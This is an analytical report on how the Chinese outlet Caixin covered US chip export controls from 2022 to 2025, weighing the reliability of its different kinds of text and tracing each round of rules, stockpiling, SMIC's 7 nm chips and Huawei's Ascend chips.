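# Caixin's coverage of US chip export controls and Chinese responses, 2022 to 2025

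## What is Caixin, and what were the chip controls it covered?

Caixin is a Beijing-based media group that publishes financial and business news in Chinese and English. From October 2022 to December 2025, it covered a series of US export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. These controls aimed to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Caixin's articles contain a good deal of testimony from people in the Chinese chip industry. How reliable this testimony is depends partly on Caixin's position in China and partly, more than one might expect, on the type of text it appears in.

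### The company and its position

Hu Shuli, a financial journalist, founded Caixin in 2009 after she and much of the staff of the magazine *Caijing* left in a conflict with its controlling owner, partly over sensitive news stories. The flagship is a Chinese-language magazine, *Caixin Weekly*. Caixin says it launched its Chinese website in 2010, incorporated its English-language arm, Caixin Global, in 2016, and introduced paid subscriptions in 2017. Most articles on both sites are now behind a paywall, and Hu said in May 2024 that Caixin had more than 1.2 million paying subscribers. Wang Shuo became editor-in-chief in January 2018, when Caixin (2018) announced that Hu would remain publisher, responsible for strategy and major decisions. She still held that post in June 2026, according to Caixin (2026).

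*China boots Caixin financial news from approved media list* (Associated Press, 2021) described Caixin as privately funded, unlike most state-run media. That is fair, but Caixin has had state-linked money from the start. Hu Shuli began with 40 million yuan from Zhejiang Daily Press, a state-owned newspaper group. China Media Capital bought a stake in December 2013. *New boss, and backing, for Hu Shuli's Caixin Media group* (South China Morning Post) described the fund as government-backed, with large state-owned firms among its shareholders. Global Neighbours reported in *HP CAPITAL Invests in Caixin Global* (2023) that a Porsche family fund completed its purchase of a "significant share" of Caixin's English-language arm in February 2023. A committee of academics, independent of Caixin's board, can appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief.

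Caixin is known for its investigations. Bloomberg reported in *China Removes Caixin From List of Official News Outlets* (2021) that Caixin's subjects included official corruption, pollution and public anger at the government. It also reported that in 2016, after one of its stories was deleted, Caixin called the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, "a government censorship organ". Hu told the *New York Times* in 2005 that her approach was to test the limits on Chinese journalists without breaking them.

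On 20 October 2021 the same regulator published a new list of news sources that Chinese websites may republish. Caixin had been on the previous list, from 2016, but was not on this one. The regulator said it had removed outlets that no longer met the conditions, performed poorly or lacked influence, but it did not mention Caixin. Radio Free Asia, in *China drops Caixin from list of news sources pre-approved to syndicate content*, pointed to another possible reason, a proposal that same month to ban private investment in news organisations.

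Because Caixin is not on the list, portals such as Sina may not carry its articles. David Bandurski, in the China Media Project's *China Updates Rules on Reposting News* (2021), added that this holds even if Caixin has given permission. He also thought the harm was easy to overstate, since Caixin already charged for much of its work and forbade unauthorised copying, and since the list does little to restrict what its reporters may investigate. Caixin's subscriber numbers kept growing after 2021, which supports his view. Some reposting also continued. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, republished a long Caixin story on chips a year later. The regulator issued another list on 14 August 2025, and the China Media Project's account of it (2025) recalled Caixin's removal but did not mention a return.

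### Five kinds of text under one name

A search for Caixin's chip coverage turns up texts of very different value, often on the same page.

The best of Caixin's coverage is original reporting. The main example is *The Sweeping Impact of New U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions* (2022), the October cover story on the first big round of controls, which credits seven reporters. Caixin's site shows only two paragraphs before the paywall, but the full text is available in Sixth Tone's reprint under the same title. A story like this is good evidence of what named analysts and lawyers thought at the time, and of what unnamed people in the industry told Caixin, though not of whether they were right. Even this story has small slips. For example, it reports in one sentence that the memory maker Yangtze Memory has mass-produced 128-layer chips since 2021, and in the next that the company has not yet mass-produced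 a 128-layer product.

Caixin also republishes articles by other news organisations. Bloomberg's *Chip Industry Braces for 'Heavy Blow' From China Export Curbs* (2022) appeared on Caixin's site a week after the first controls, and reported that the US toolmaker Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million of sales in a quarter. The article is evidence of what Bloomberg found, but not of Caixin's reporting or Chinese opinion, and citing both Bloomberg and the Caixin page for the figure counts one source twice.

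Caixin's *Editorial Policy* attributes the opinions in commentaries to their authors alone. One commentary on the chip controls, *Why U.S.' Chip Curbs on China Could Backfire* (2024), argues that they are unlikely to stop the industry's long-term growth. Its central statistic, a ratio that rose from 1.6 to 3.1, also appears in *Four Things to Know*, a piece of original reporting by Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) from the same month. They credit the statistic to Gao Ruidong, chief economist of the Chinese brokerage Everbright Securities, who probably also wrote the commentary, so the two articles do not independently confirm it.

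Part of *Caixin Weekly* appears in English as machine translation, labelled "AI Translation" with a warning about inaccuracies. In the English version of *U.S., China Ease Rare Earth and Chip Export Controls* (Liu and Lu, 2025), China's commerce ministry confirms that the United States will lift "relevant restrictions on Chinese imports". The Chinese sentence printed above it refers more broadly to the United States cancelling its restrictive measures against China, which could include export controls on chips, the article's subject. Such translations are usable for names, dates and the general outline of a story, but an argument that depends on exact wording needs the Chinese text.

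The weakest texts are the summaries marked "AI generated, for reference only" that Caixin attaches to paywalled articles. The summary of *Nvidia Welcomes U.S. Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) dates a 4,348% jump in the revenue of Cambricon, a Chinese maker of AI chips, to the first half of 2024 in one place and the first half of 2025 in another. It also has a stray tag, "[election_info]", in the middle of a sentence. The summary of Liu and Lu's article gives an Australian mining company the Chinese name of the chip firm Enflame. The summary of the 2024 commentary turns Gao's ratio into growth in shipments via third countries, from 1.6 to 3.1 with no unit, and dates the second figure to "early 2024". This is meaningless as written, but Du and colleagues explain that the ratio compares the revenue of leading US companies with recorded US exports of chipmaking machinery, and that the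 later figure covers the first three quarters of 2024.

Caixin's policy requires human review of all AI-generated text before publication, so either a reviewer missed these errors or the review was light. A summary can show that an article touched on a subject, but its numbers need checking, and a claim based on a summary should be labeled as unchecked.

### Unnamed sources and official limits

The October 2022 cover story quotes no employee of a Chinese chip company by name. The people it does name are two analysts at the research firm ICwise, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, and the head of the US toolmaker Lam Research, whose remarks date from that July. It identifies everyone else only by descriptions such as "an executive at a chip design enterprise", "a state-owned semiconductor investor" and "a source at a foundry". Du and colleagues' December 2024 article likewise quotes consultants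 and a brokerage economist by name, but employees of chip and equipment makers anonymously.

Caixin's rules allow anonymity only where the information matters to the public and nobody will give it on the record, and editors must know who the source is. For contentious claims, the rules call for documents or at least two independent sources "whenever possible". This offers some protection against fabrication, but less against an insider who benefits from sounding confident or from appearing to need a subsidy.

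The reasons people in the industry stay unnamed mostly have to be inferred. The most direct testimony comes from Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, in Export Compliance Daily's *Assessing State of China Chip Innovation Growing More Challenging, Expert Says* (2024). Triolo wrote that Beijing had grown cautious about advertising its successes for fear of inviting new controls, and that the subject had become much more sensitive than in 2021. He also found it hard to talk to people in the industry. Engineers who boast in print of replacing American tools may get their employer blacklisted, while admitting that production would stop without those tools may alarm investors and officials.

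The known cases of censorship on this subject predate the 2022 controls. In April 2018, after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American parts, censors deleted WeChat posts containing the words "chip" and "crisis", along with a long analysis of ZTE's failure to invest in core chip technology, according to Global Voices' *Censored on WeChat* (2019). That December, a leaked directive ordered websites to carry only "authoritative reports" from state media on the arrest of Huawei's Meng Wanzhou, according to Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin*. Another leaked directive, from May 2019, banned all websites from publishing news or commentary on the trade war with the United States, according to China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2019).

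These orders show that the authorities have treated the subject as sensitive and were willing to suppress it at tense moments. They do not establish that any such order bound Caixin between 2022 and 2025, and a gap in its coverage is not evidence of one. Some evidence also points the other way. In 2023, Chinese state media celebrated the 7-nanometre chip in a Huawei phone. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that the chip was more advanced than earlier US restrictions on Huawei and the chip's manufacturer had aimed to allow. In 2022, Caixin quoted a person close to local policymakers as saying that domestic equipment was "not enough" to support a production line like those then running.

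### How chips depend on one another, and how the controls work

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Engineers design it with electronic design automation (EDA) software. A factory, or fab, then builds it on a silicon wafer by repeatedly printing patterns, etching and depositing material, with different machines for each step. Finally, the processor goes into a package beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. A country needs all of these to make a competitive AI chip by itself.

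China depended on foreign suppliers at every stage of chip production. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, held 80% to 90% of its market for design software, according to the machine-written summary of Liu and Lu's article. An employee of a leading Chinese AI chip maker told Du and colleagues that most Chinese products relied on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Washington had already barred the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from supplying its most advanced packaging method to mainland firms. China's deepest dependence is on manufacturing tools, because every chip is made with them. McGuire (2025) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that tools account for 70% to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab.

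A node is a generation of chipmaking process, named in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean more advanced processes, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Processes of 28 nm and above count as mature. Manufacturers still use them to make chips for cars, appliances and many other products, and the early controls mostly did not restrict them. Some tools work for both mature and advanced nodes, which makes regulation difficult because a fab can order a machine for mature nodes and use it for advanced ones.

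The October 2022 rules set chip production thresholds at 16 or 14 nm for logic chips, which do the computing; 18 nm for DRAM, a computer's working memory; and 128 layers for NAND, which stores files. Caixin's cover story presents these as thresholds for the chips under control. American Affairs, a US policy journal, gives the same numbers but explains more clearly that they determine when a licence is needed to support a factory making such chips, whether with tools or with the work of Americans. AI chips themselves fell under separate limits on computing power.

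The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. Its Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled US goods or technology without a licence. Because the list applies to specific recipients, a supplier may be free to ship a machine to one Chinese fab but need a licence to ship the same machine to another. A less severe "unverified" list covers companies whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check, and BIS can move a company to the Entity List if it remains unchecked. Wang Xiaolong of ICwise told Caixin that companies risk being blacklisted if they refuse an inspection and exposing key information if they accept one.

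The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to certain products made abroad with US technology, even if they never enter the United States. For example, TSMC made phone chips in Taiwan for Huawei's design unit, HiSilicon. Because TSMC's fabs used American technology, the rule brought those chips under US control, and TSMC had to stop making them.

Gao told Caixin in 2024 that the Foreign Direct Product Rule had previously covered foreign chipmaking tools only if they contained more than 25% US components. This confuses the rule with the separate *de minimis* rule, which applies the 25% threshold to the value of American content in a foreign product. The Foreign Direct Product Rule depends on the technology used to make the product and has no percentage threshold.

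### The rounds of control

The main steps up to the end of 2025 follow in chronological order. Nikkei Asia's *U.S. Tells Nvidia to Halt Shipping Some AI Chips to China Immediately* (2023), which Caixin republished, dates the second big round to 18 October 2023, one day later than the date in Washington. The entries for April and late May 2025 are based on the machine-written summary of Liu and Lu's article. Lichtenbaum's *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) covers the guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

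- **September 2022:** Washington bars Nvidia and AMD from selling their leading AI chips to China.
- **7 October 2022:** BIS issues the first broad rules, on AI chips, supercomputers, chipmaking tools and the work of Americans in Chinese fabs.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS tightens its definition of an advanced AI chip and requires licences for shipments to more than 40 countries, to prevent resale to China.
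- **2 December 2024:** BIS adds 140 companies to the Entity List and restricts HBM and 24 types of chipmaking tool.
- **13 January 2025:** BIS announces the "AI diffusion" rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration abandons in May.
- **April 2025:** Washington halts sales to China of the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS warns companies everywhere that Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend, probably breach US rules.
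- **Late May 2025:** The Commerce Department has the three big suppliers of design software stop sales to China, and lifts the ban by 3 July.
- **15 July 2025:** Nvidia announces that Washington will allow H20 sales again; in August Washington asks for 15% of the revenue.
- **29 September 2025:** BIS extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspends the change for a year in November.
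- **8 December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China if it pays the US government 25% of the proceeds.

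## How did Caixin report each round of US controls?

Until the end of 2024, Caixin covered the controls mainly as a technical matter, reporting which chips, machines and companies they affected. In 2025 its stories turned to tariffs, rare earths and payments to the US government, mostly because Washington had begun to trade the controls for concessions.

### October 2022: machines and people

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the October 2022 rules a massive shift from a chip policy that had mostly left matters to the market. The rules exploited American dominance in AI chip designs, design software, chipmaking tools and their components. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, BIS wrote three new foreign direct product rules, required licences for goods going into advanced fabs and supercomputers, and restricted what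 Americans could do in Chinese chip production.

Caixin's first long report, *Can Beefed Up U.S. Chip Restrictions Energize China's Local Tech Push?* (Caixin Global, 2022), opened by stating that the United States had "effectively severed" China's supply of high-end chips and the equipment to make them. It then turned to the 31 organisations newly added to the unverified list, which faced the dilemma over inspections that Wang Xiaolong described.

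Near the top, the cover story reported that Chinese companies had expected wider export controls but not restrictions on staff. Dai Menghao, the lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, said the rules treated Americans in Chinese chip plants as strictly as people involved in nuclear, biological and missile proliferation. An investor said it was "inhuman" to make them choose between giving up US citizenship and quitting. An executive at a chip design company said key technical experts might have to leave the memory maker ChangXin, the toolmaker Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, and SMIC.

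This is the most useful thing the story adds to the text of the rules, though it is vague on scale. Caixin didn't say how many people were affected, and it based its claim that many Americans were leaving on "news" that had been circulating. The choice was also less stark on paper than the investor suggested, because under the rules Americans were told to apply for a permit. Rhodium Group's *All In* gives better evidence that the measure caused disruption. It reports that the Chinese fabs of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC were left rushing to get licences overnight, and that a year later BIS wrote exemptions for partner countries to limit the unintended damage.

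A state-owned semiconductor investor told Caixin that Lam Research had stopped supplying parts and equipment to its Chinese clients from 10 October. An investor close to the matter confirmed that Lam's engineers at those clients had all left the country. Neither source spoke for Lam or for a fab, so their claims need similar care. Caixin also wrote "its Chinese clients" without qualification, although the rules were aimed at plants making advanced chips. The consequence it drew is still plausible, because fabs rely on toolmakers for repairs. Someone in the memory industry said some equipment would need replacing within a couple of years.

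The story observed that BIS's production thresholds matched the most advanced technology that Chinese companies then had in mass production. By Caixin's own figures, this was nearly right. SMIC was producing at 14 nm and, by one of the story's two accounts, Yangtze Memory was producing at 128 layers. ChangXin's 19 nm process was just outside the 18 nm limit for DRAM, but the 17 nm process it was developing would fall within it. A state-owned investor said Chinese chipmakers might get stuck at that level.

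The opening paragraphs also overstated the rules by saying they would soon limit production of the chips in household appliances and mobile phones. Further down, Caixin described the rules more accurately, writing that they did not affect less advanced devices and that the chips in phones and self-driving cars fell below the limit on computing power.

Caixin also covered losses on the American side. China accounted for 33% of revenue at Applied Materials, 35% at Lam and 26% at KLA, according to ICwise, whose chief analyst, Gu Wenjun, called the policy a "double-edged sword".

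### October 2023: closing the A800 loophole

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. The rules were based on both a chip's computing power and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains that Nvidia and other companies reduced the data exchange speed but kept the computing power unchanged.

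In October 2023 BIS replaced the communication-speed test with a density test, according to CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*. BIS measures a chip's raw computing power as "total processing performance" (TPP), and divides TPP by the area of the silicon in square millimetres to get "performance density". A data-centre chip needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

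Rhodium Group's figures for Nvidia's A100 show why BIS wanted both tests. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04, which makes its TPP about 4,990, just over the first limit. If a designer split it into two chips of half the size, each would have a TPP of only about 2,495, but their density would be 6.04, so both would still fail the second test. The A800 kept the A100's computing power, so it failed too. A senior US official quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US further restricts China from AI chips to hinder military development* confirmed that the rules would halt sales of the A800 and H800.

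BIS also went further than US allies on lithography machines, which print the patterns on wafers. The Dutch government required licences for the NXT:2000i, made by the Dutch company ASML, and for anything more precise. The US rules covered machines as old as the NXT:1970Ci, two generations earlier. BIS also blacklisted Biren and Moore Threads, two of China's leading designers of AI chips.

Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About Tightened U.S. Rules Over Chip Exports* (2023) came out two days after the rules. It reported new parameters for restricted chips, a longer list of tools, and more Chinese firms on the Entity List. Caixin took these changes from the BIS press release and described their aim as closing loopholes and further blocking China's access to American technology. Only two paragraphs are outside the paywall, and they quote nobody in China.

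Caixin Global's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), published almost two years later, gives a fuller public account. It mentions the A800 and H800, puts the number of newly listed firms at 13, and notes that the extra restrictions on ASML's machines applied to certain Chinese plants. All of this agrees with the outside analyses.

### December 2024: the whole supply chain

Caixin published two long pieces on the next round within a week, and they opened very differently. Du, Liu and Qin (2024) began *Why the U.S. Is Targeting AI Chip Exports to China*, published on 7 December, by reporting that the timing, depth and breadth of the ban had shocked the industry in China and abroad. Someone at a leading foreign memory maker told them that Washington had not talked to companies beforehand. The English explainer of 13 December, by largely the same reporters, opened with industry insiders and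 experts who expected a "limited negative impact" on Chinese companies. Much further down, it quoted a senior industry insider who said the new controls dealt a "fatal blow" to China's chip supply chain.

The list of blacklisted companies supports the alarm more than the opening does. King & Wood Mallesons calculated for the explainer by Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) that 71% of the 140 additions (about 99 companies) made chipmaking equipment, 7% (about 10) made advanced materials and 5% (about 7) made design software. Earlier rounds had mostly hit chip manufacturers and designers such as SMIC and Huawei, while this one hit the companies that were supposed to replace American suppliers.

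BIS also restricted 24 types of chipmaking tools and three types of software for developing or producing chips. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, many of the restrictions were meant to obstruct multipatterning, in which a fab exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns from an older lithography machine. SMIC had made its 7 nm chips this way.

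The control on high-bandwidth memory was the part aimed most directly at AI. BIS based it on "memory bandwidth density", which is the gigabytes per second a memory stack can transfer divided by its area in square millimetres. The control applies to any stack with a density above 2, which for a stack of 100 square millimetres means more than 200 gigabytes per second. Halving both the area and the speed leaves the density unchanged, so using more, smaller stacks does not avoid the control. Du and colleagues quoted BIS's statement that every stack then in production exceeded the limit. A person familiar with China's chip policy told them that the control in effect covered HBM2 (the second generation) and all later generations.

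CSIS gives a different number, 3.3, as the point where the country-wide ban starts. The two figures are separate thresholds. Between 2 and 3.3, where HBM2 falls, exporters could still sell to China if they sold directly to the final user and the memory did not go into AI chips. Above 3.3, or 330 gigabytes per second on the example stack, they were almost certain to be refused. Caixin's explainer left out the exception for the lower range, but the omission changes little for a Chinese maker of AI chips.

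A more serious error concerns foreign toolmakers. The economist Gao Ruidong told Caixin's reporters that US controls would now apply to anything manufactured with American technology, such as Dutch lithography tools and South Korean memory components. The new rule was broad, and could cover a machine merely because it contained a chip made with American tools. But CSIS explains that the rule exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, and that BIS excused 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, from certain licence requirements. Gao therefore overstated the rule's reach over Dutch tools, but was closer to right about South Korean components, because South Korea was not among the 33.

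### January to May 2025: one rule dropped, one chip stopped

Caixin covered the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 heavily. It first ran a Wall Street Journal article, *U.S. Targets China With New AI Curbs, Overriding Nvidia's Objections* (Fitch and Lin, 2025), and then at least three pieces of its own. The rule covered AI chips and some model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. According to the machine-written summary of Caixin Global's *How New U.S. AI Export Controls Will Work* (2025), the rule divided countries into trusted allies such as Japan, barred countries such as China, and a middle group subject to quotas, including Singapore.

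The summary's figure for the quota is almost certainly ten times too high. It gives 7.9 billion TPP, "equivalent to around 50,000 advanced GPUs" (the processors used as AI chips). But Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP per chip. At that rate, 50,000 chips come to 800 million TPP. Large numbers in Chinese use units of 100 million, a common source of such translation mistakes.

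Caixin's last piece on the subject that month was *China Was Ready for Biden's 11th-Hour Tech Export Rules* (2025). Its public paragraphs explain the rule but give no evidence that China was ready. The claim was never tested, because BIS began to withdraw the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Caixin's timeline, published that July, lists the January requirements without mentioning the withdrawal, so a reader would think they were still in force.

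By then Washington had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, the chip that Nvidia designed for China after it could no longer sell the A800 and H800 there. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The business site Verdict reported the official reason, which was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. RFA's *US hits China with export restrictions on chips used for DeepSeek* (2025) described the decision as part of a strategy of pressure during the tariff dispute.

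Exovera's *Chinese Views on BIS Licensing Requirements* (2025), a survey of the Chinese press that spring, counted Caixin Global among a smaller group of outlets stressing that Chinese companies still relied on foreign chips. This is some evidence that Caixin did not simply repeat confident claims about self-sufficiency.

Caixin Global's headline on the May guidance about Huawei's Ascend chips, *U.S. Blocks Use of Huawei's Most Advanced Chips* (2025), is stronger than the article's opening. The opening says the United States was "attempting to limit" use of the chips and that BIS considered their development and production "likely" to violate export controls. The machine-written summary names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and mentions severe penalties. BIS could threaten companies that deal with the United States, but it had no practical means of stopping a Chinese company from using a Chinese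 chip in China.

### June to November 2025: chips for rare earths

The controls openly became part of a trade negotiation in the summer. On 9 and 10 June, Chinese and American delegations met in London and agreed on the "London Framework", a name used by both the negotiators and Liu and Lu. China would speed up exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, and the United States would cancel restrictive measures. By 3 July the three big suppliers of design software had confirmed to Caixin that they could sell to China again, about five weeks after Washington had stopped them, according to the article's machine-written summary.

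Next, Nvidia announced the return of the H20 chip on 15 July. A day later, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that the H20's return was part of the rare-earth negotiations. The chip had not changed since April, when the stated concern was supercomputers, so Lutnick's remark is the clearest sign in Caixin's coverage that Washington was now bargaining with a control it had justified on technical grounds.

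Caixin's quick English reports were more exact than its magazine about whether Washington had lifted the restrictions. Liu and Lu opened with Nvidia announcing that Washington "had lifted" them. Caixin Global's *Nvidia to Restart AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) said that Nvidia had applied for a licence and that officials had assured it the licence would be granted. Caixin Global's *Nvidia Will Soon Be Allowed to Resume Sales of AI Chips* (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told reporters in Beijing that the US government was still processing the licences and that no new orders had come in. The first licences followed in August, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

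Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* called the decision a sharp break from the Biden-era controls. This seems overstated with regard to access, because Nvidia had built the H20 to comply with those controls and could sell it until April. The break was in the terms, as Trump's officials asked what China, and soon Nvidia, would give in return for the chip, rather than whether it was below the limit, as Biden's had.

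Caixin Global's *U.S. Tightens Export Controls to Cover Subsidiaries of Blacklisted Firms* (2025) also first presented the rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones as a tightening of the law, but the rule was on hold six weeks later. The article's machine-written summary described the rule as closing a major loophole and listed the number of Chinese-affiliated entities already on the list as more than 1,300.

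Caixin's two reports on the suspension, both from 11 November, differ in tone. Caixin Global's *U.S. Formally Suspends Sweeping Export Control Rule for One Year* (2025) opens by saying that the United States had temporarily halted a rule that "swept in thousands of Chinese firms". Caixin's Chinese-language report, *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025), opens by saying that the United States had kept its promise after talks in Kuala Lumpur. It adds that BIS removed a Chinese subsidiary of the American distributor Arrow Electronics from the Entity List on the same day.

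In return, China suspended the rare-earth controls it had announced on 9 October, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The English article's summary wrongly places this agreement between Trump and Xi in Kuala Lumpur; they met in Busan, South Korea. Another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, notes that the treasury secretary first announced the suspension of the US rule, in a television interview on 30 October, rather than BIS, which had written it.

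### December 2025: the H200 and its price

After Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Caixin Global's *U.S. to Allow Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China With 25% Cut* (2025) put the payment in the headline and opened with Trump's conditions and Xi's positive response. Nvidia told Caixin that the decision was "a welcome approach". A week later, Caixin Global's commentary *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) called the decision a win for Chinese diplomacy and the latest trade of "rare earths for chips".

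Allowing the H200 was a bigger technical step than the summer's H20 trade. The H20 was designed to stay under the US limits, but the H200, at about 16,000 TPP, is at more than three times the 4,800 limit that BIS set in 2023. Washington kept its ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

The formal rule came in January 2026. Caixin Global's *U.S. Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026) reported that BIS had moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so each sale still needed approval. That requirement seems to have mattered. Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Washington had received applications to supply Chinese companies with 3.4 million controlled chips of various kinds and had approved 879,000, about a quarter. Many of the approved chips had not shipped, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

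The US has kept adding technical restrictions alongside bargaining. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' rental of AI chips in foreign data centres. Caixin led with the cap on computing power for Chinese customers, equivalent to about 750 H200s per data centre or group of linked ones. It called that amount almost useless for training models that need clusters of 10,000 chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need a licence. A week earlier, BIS had extended its suspension of the ownership rule, but only until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

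## What did Caixin report about stockpiling, SMIC and Huawei's Ascend chips?

Chinese companies prepared for the controls by buying foreign chips and tools while they could and by making more of their own. Many people told Caixin's reporters about shortages and software problems, but the reporters' main articles give few figures on how many advanced chips Chinese factories could produce.

### Stockpiling

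Chinese firms' biggest purchases were of chipmaking equipment. They imported almost $26 billion of it from January to July 2024, more than the previous record from 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Imports of Chip Gear Hit Record $26 Billion This Year* (2024), which Caixin republished. Bloomberg took the total from Chinese customs data and attributed it to firms buying ahead of tighter restrictions. The total is reliable, but it doesn't separate stockpiling from ordinary expansion. Chinese chipmakers were also building new production lines for mature chips and would have needed tools for those anyway.

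Caixin mostly reported a shortage of AI chips. In March 2023 Yin Qi, chief executive of the AI company Megvii, told its reporters that China had only about 40,000 of Nvidia's A100s, according to *China's AI Charge Part 3* (2023). This is one executive's estimate and covers only the A100. Tencent and ByteDance tried to stock up on Nvidia's H800, but had received none of their large orders when Washington stopped sales that October, according to Li (2023) in *US Asks Nvidia to Immediately Stop Export AI Chip to China*.

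Caixin's *China’s Dwindling AI Chip Stockpile Leaves Little Room for Sora Copycats* (2024) reported that by May 2024 China's "dwindling stocks of advanced hardware" were one reason Chinese tech companies hesitated to compete with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The article's machine-written summary mentions scarcity and rising prices but not how many chips were left.

Better numbers for the next rush come from outside Caixin. Nikkei Asia, citing a person briefed on the matter, reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia for about a million H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, before Washington halted sales of the chip in April 2025. Nvidia delivered fewer than that before the ban.

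Companies also hoarded HBM. In December 2024 an employee of a leading Chinese AI chip maker told Du and colleagues that domestic firms still held "some inventory", which would limit the short-term effect of the new controls. That understated the stockpile, which Epoch AI, a research group, puts at more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. The employee was right about the short term, because Huawei used much of this memory in 2025. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

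### SMIC and the Mate 60 Pro

Caixin reported that SMIC was already developing 10 nm and 7 nm processes in October 2022, when a state-owned investor feared it would get stuck at 14 nm. On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without advertising it. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found evidence that SMIC had made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000s, with a 7 nm process called N+2.

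Caixin's English coverage of the phone was cautious and left out the main news. *Huawei Quietly Debuts Flagship Smartphone in Effort to Ride Sales Wave* (2023) noted that Huawei had given no details of the chip. A week later, *New Huawei Handset Selling Fast in China as Chip Speculation Swirls* (Liu, Qin and Cheng, 2023) was mostly about sales. A distributor in Chongqing told the reporters that its first delivery had covered only about 20% of preorders. The reporters used software tests and teardown videos to identify the chip as probably the Kirin 9000s, but did not mention SMIC or the 7 nm process.

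Other Caixin reporting went further, judging by China Policy's *Huawei phone sparks speculation on chip breakthrough*, a digest of Chinese press reports. Industry insiders told Caixin that the process looked similar to TSMC's 7 nm. As share prices soared, Caixin and the portal Sina also cautioned that nobody had said who made the chip, with which machines, at what cost, or whether the maker could produce it in large numbers. The yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was also unknown. Caixin noted that Huawei's previous 5G phone chip, made by TSMC, had used a 5 nm process. The Kirin 9000s was therefore less advanced than what Huawei could buy in 2020, though it was a big advance on 14 nm for SMIC.

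In April 2024 Caixin republished Bloomberg's *Huawei’s New Phone Sports Latest Version of Made-in-China Chip* (2024), which named SMIC as the manufacturer and reported that Huawei's next phones used a newer version of the chip, so the first had not been a one-off. Fortune (2024) reported that March that American equipment had helped to make the Mate 60 Pro's chip. Progress then slowed. Fortune (2024) reported that TechInsights found in December that Huawei's Mate 70 Pro Plus still had a 7 nm processor, despite rumours of 5 nm.

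The investor's fear about 14 nm was therefore wrong, but SMIC has since moved only slowly beyond 7 nm. Its newest process, N+3, is an enhanced 7 nm process meant to perform like 5 nm, according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

None of these Caixin articles gives SMIC's 7 nm capacity. Liu and Han (2025) come closest in their October cover story, *U.S. and Chinese Chipmakers Tread Different Paths in AI Gold Rush*. They wrote that demand for phone chips was already stretching SMIC's production lines and that yields for more complex AI chips were below 20%, but named no source for the yield. Two people told Nikkei Asia that China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

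A yield below 20% for Ascend chips is plausible even though SMIC could supply chips for millions of phones. One defect can ruin a whole die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit, so larger dies fail more often. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−D × A), where D is defects per unit area and A is die area. Each of the two main dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, while TechInsights measured the Kirin 9000s phone chip at 107. If 20% of the large dies work, the same defect density would leave about 77% of the phone chips working.

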